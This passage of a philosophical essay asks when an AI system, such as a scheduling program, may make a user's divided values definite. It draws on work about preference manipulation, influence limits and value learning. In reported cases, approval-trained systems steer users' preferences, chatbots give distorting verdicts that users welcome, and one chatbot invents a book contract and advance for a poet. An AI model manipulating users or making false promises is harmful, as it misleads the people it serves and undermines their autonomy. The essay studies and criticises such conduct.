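The system would get the same score by steering Dana towards family. Kanwal and Tran argue more generally that if alignment just means satisfying the preferences people express, we can't tell a system that respects people's preferences from one that has changed them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training that rewards approval may favour whatever makes Dana easier to please.

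An obvious safeguard is to forbid the system from influencing a person's attitudes. Kanwal and Tran discuss such a rule from Carroll and colleagues, which lets a system adopt a plan only if the plan is at least as good as inaction according to every reward function in the model. Inaction always passes this test, so they expect that a system following the rule would often do nothing, which would be little use to Dana.

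The argument from influence is a reason for a system to refuse to sharpen a user's attitudes deliberately, and to be careful about sharpening them as a side effect, even when the user is pleased with the result. Her approval can't show that the change was acceptable, because the change helped to produce that approval.

### Leaving values vague is also a choice

Stuart Armstrong's essay *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* (2017) opens with a survey from 1950. In it, 36% of Americans agreed that communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. When interviewers reversed the order, 90% agreed about the American journalists and 73% about the communist ones. Armstrong thinks that a few people had firm views on press freedom or national security, but that most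 had weak versions of both, and the first question brought out one more strongly than the other. He says it is a mistake to ask which answers showed the respondents' real values.

Another of his essays, *Learning values, or defining them?*, explains the mistake with two questions. The first is whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars, which has an answer even though we may never find it out. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which Diego Maradona scored with his hand. We already know all the relevant facts about the match, and the answer depends on whether "winning" means getting the official result or playing by the rules.

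Researchers often describe a method of learning values as a procedure P for finding a person's true reward function R. Armstrong thinks they should usually drop R and ask whether P is a good definition of the person's values, because thinking about R leads people to try to improve P's accuracy instead of asking whether they want its results. For example, we could define Dana's values as "whatever best explains last year's bookings" and then ask whether she would want that definition to count the Saturdays when she went to work because her boss was watching.

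Armstrong concludes that making human values exact is "not value-free". This counts against refusal because leaving them inexact isn't value-free either. One commenter complained that he was forcing human "squishiness" into a consistent shape. A reply pointed out that once an AI system can read human behaviour, someone has to specify which squishiness to preserve. Even if Dana's program leaves her divided, its designer still has to make a value judgement in choosing a rule for booking her Saturdays.

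Armstrong's argument shows that nobody should present an exact version of Dana's values as a discovery, but not that someone must produce one. He is concerned with very powerful systems, which might need detailed instructions for situations nobody has faced yet. A calendar program can work with just a rule for booking Saturdays, and it can label this a booking rule rather than an account of what she values.

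Armstrong also sees a danger in his own position. If contingent facts determine our values, a clever enough system could change our values by changing those facts. But if no such facts count, our values stay underdetermined and the system has nothing to aim at. The risk that a system will influence our values is a reason for it to refuse to make them definite, but that influence is hard to separate from the learning that makes the system useful.

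### When people ask for a verdict

People often want help making up their minds. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort one of the three.

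In the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements, nearly all the users actively sought a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?". They rarely pushed back when the chatbot called a partner toxic or told them what they deserved. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest this could reflect a conflict between short-term preferences and long-term interests, or a robust human wish to defer.

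We therefore can't tell from someone's request whether sharpening is good for them. But a flat refusal would be a poor response to a person who has thought hard and wants another opinion. In Sharma and colleagues' scheme, an ideal reply helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives without judging.

This is good advice for most people, but it assumes that they have values to clarify. Sharma and colleagues count a value judgement as distorted when it isn't authentic to the person's values, which they think each person must discover for herself. If it is indeterminate whether Dana values family more, she can't discover the answer. A chatbot that told her to look for what she "really" valued would be treating her values as already definite, as a reward model does. It would be better to tell her that she may have to decide.

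### In defence of staying divided

Harry Frankfurt thought a person should be wholehearted, and he regarded ambivalence as a kind of illness of the will. If he was right, a program that left Dana divided would leave her unwell. David Velleman disagreed, citing Freud's patient known as the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. On Velleman's reading, the man was ill because he tried to disown his hatred, and he would have done better to accept that he felt both.

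There are other reasons to leave someone undecided. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares how people and language models answer moral dilemmas, argues that indecision can be a sign of unresolved moral conflict or of a need to think further, and not merely noise or incapacity. The language models usually committed to an answer with little hesitation. If Dana asked one of them about her priorities, a quick answer might end her thinking too soon.

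The philosopher Agnes Callard describes aspiration as working towards a value one doesn't yet fully understand. A new parent may begin with only a vague sense of what is good about family life and learn the rest by living it. While she is learning, it may be indeterminate how much she values family life, and that isn't a defect. Dana's case is less like this, because ten years is a long time to spend working towards a value.

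Her division also burdens other people. Her daughter doesn't know which Saturdays to expect her, and the client can't plan either. This gives Dana a strong reason to settle what she will do, but she could do that without settling what she values. She could promise to attend every gala this term and keep the promise while remaining as divided as before.

Someone living a divided life can also drift into a major change. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) uses Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, in which a person faces a life-changing choice as her own, and drifting, in which she undergoes the change through inertia. Ji worries that AI systems can make drifting feel like opting. If Dana's program never raised the subject, its bookings might gradually lead her to miss most of her daughter's childhood without ever choosing to. So the program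 may sometimes have to raise the subject, even though asking could make her attitude more definite.

### Proposals for governing influence

Kanwal and Tran offer the most detailed recent proposal. They want a system to improve people's lives within limits on how it changes them, and they suggest five such limits.

Inner coherence limits how much a person's wants, goals, identity and values conflict over time. They measure this as

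*J*₁ = Σ γᵗ*D*ₜ ≤ ε,

where *D*ₜ is the amount of conflict in period *t*, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and ε is the most conflict the designers will tolerate. Bounded influence limits how far the system moves the person from where she would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. If Δₜ is the size of that gap in period *t*, then

*J*₂ = ΣΔₜ ≤ *B*,

where *B* is the total influence that the designers allow. A separate limit applies to the gap in any single period.

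For Dana, these two limits can conflict. Suppose *D* is 0.4 and Δ is 0 in each week that she is divided, and *D* is 0 and Δ is 0.5 in each week after she makes up her mind. Suppose also that neither quantity is discounted and that each total must stay at or below 10 over fifty weeks.

- If the program leaves her divided, *J*₁ is 50 × 0.4 = 20, which is too much conflict.
- If it gets her to make up her mind after ten weeks, *J*₁ falls to 4, but *J*₂ is 40 × 0.5 = 20, which is too much influence.

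She would have to make up her mind within 25 weeks to satisfy the limit on conflict, but not before 30 weeks to satisfy the limit on influence. With a higher ε the program could leave her alone, and with a higher *B* it could sharpen her attitude, so the designers' numbers would decide the question. (Kanwal and Tran also describe ε as a limit on the conflict that the system induces. If we counted only that, the program could leave Dana as it found her.)

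Another of their limits, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not regret too much of what happened when she looks back at the end. But she might approve whether the program had made her wholehearted about work or about family, so this limit doesn't determine which change the program should make, or whether it should make either.

Epistemic integrity forbids making factual errors worse when they affect what someone wants, so the program couldn't exaggerate what the workshop would do for Dana's career. The rule is useful, but a factual error isn't why she is divided. The remaining limit, empowerment under uncertainty, requires a system to preserve people's options when its estimates of their preferences are uncertain, conflicting or unstable. This comes closest to refusing to make an indeterminate attitude definite, but it wouldn't help if the program had asked Dana at her desk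 so many times that it now estimated with confidence that she preferred work.

Kanwal and Tran accept that they do not specify the measures, limits or baseline, and that other constraints would also fit their approach. Their contribution is to make a designer state these choices openly.

Ji is mainly concerned with larger decisions, and begins with a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems. A chatbot praised his poems, offered him a contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and sent him to meet an agent who never came. He later took more than five hundred pages of chat records to the company's office to ask for an explanation. The chatbot had turned a vague hope into a definite plan that depended on things that didn't exist.

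Ji argues that such systems should state what they can't predict and which values their advice assumes, fit their advice to the person's circumstances, and help people return to alternatives that earlier advice had closed off. If Dana asked about going part-time, the program would have to tell her that it couldn't predict what that life would mean to her, keep a record of its assumptions, and help her find full-time work again if the plan failed. Nobody has tested whether this would leave people better able to choose.

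*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) is more concerned with the risk of refusing too much. It cites the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change what we value in ways we can't foresee. An assistant that holds people to their present values might keep them from such experiences, so the paper proposes that the assistant update its model of the user quickly. That would suit someone whose values had changed, but Dana's profile would switch from "family" after Sunday's conversation to "work" after Monday's. If the program had influenced her answer, updating quickly would also make it adopt the result of its own influence sooner.

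Two other papers ask which changes a system should accept. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) says a system should ideally follow legitimate changes in people's moral preferences and perhaps ignore illegitimate ones, and that designers need to know what caused a change. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) asks whether an assistant should preserve existing preferences or encourage legitimate changes, and what could make a change legitimate. Dana's case doesn't fit either option well, because she has no definite preference on this question to preserve or change.

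### Five conditions and one request

Suppose that in May, Dana tells her program she is tired of being pulled both ways and asks it to help her put family first. We can use her request to test five conditions under which it might be permissible for a system to make an indeterminate attitude definite.

**Dana asks for it.** *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) distinguishes guidance that users authorise to help them live by their higher goals from guidance that others impose. Dana's request looks like consent, but she might make it at home on Sunday and then write from her desk on Monday that the program should stop bothering her. Armstrong notes a similar problem: we can decide whether our drunken behaviour shows our true values, but we will probably decide while sober. A commenter on his essay mentions a legend about people who acted only on decisions they had approved both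 drunk and sober. The program could likewise wait until Dana had asked both at home and at work. But if she only ever asks at home, the program would never act, and she would stay in the state she wants to leave.

**She can see it happen.** This condition rules out secretly rearranging her week so that work becomes unpleasant. But suppose the program sends her a photograph of her daughter every Friday and explains why. She sees exactly what it is doing, but the photographs may work by making her feel guilty, and knowing this may not stop them from working. The condition doesn't settle whether that is acceptable help.

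Dana can delete a line from her profile or cancel a booking until the deadline, but she has no comparable way to restore an attitude. If she has come to value family more by July, she probably won't want to go back, but the same would be true if the program had steered her toward work. If she does want to go back, stopping the photographs may not be enough.

**It covers one decision.** An answer about this Saturday's gala shouldn't determine where she goes on holiday. But a single decision can have very large effects. If she asks for help deciding whether to go part-time, the answer will settle most of her weekends for years. Fifty separate bookings, each small, may also add up to a ranking she never approved.

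**The program shouldn't treat the result as evidence of what Dana wanted all along.** It should record that she decided to put family first in May, after asking for help, not that she already valued it more in April. Suppose that by July her words, plans and feelings all favour family. If the program ignores this evidence because it helped to produce it, it will treat her as divided when she no longer is. But if it relies on the evidence fully, it may act on a change that fades when the photographs stop. The condition settles what the program should record about April, but not how much weight it should give the evidence from July.

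Under these conditions, the program can still handle her request reasonably. It can ask her again on a working day, agree with her on a one-month trial, tell her what it will send and why, and date everything it records. When the month ends, it should stop sending the photographs and see how she spends the next few weekends. If she returns to her old pattern, it should record that too, and not resume sending them unless she asks.
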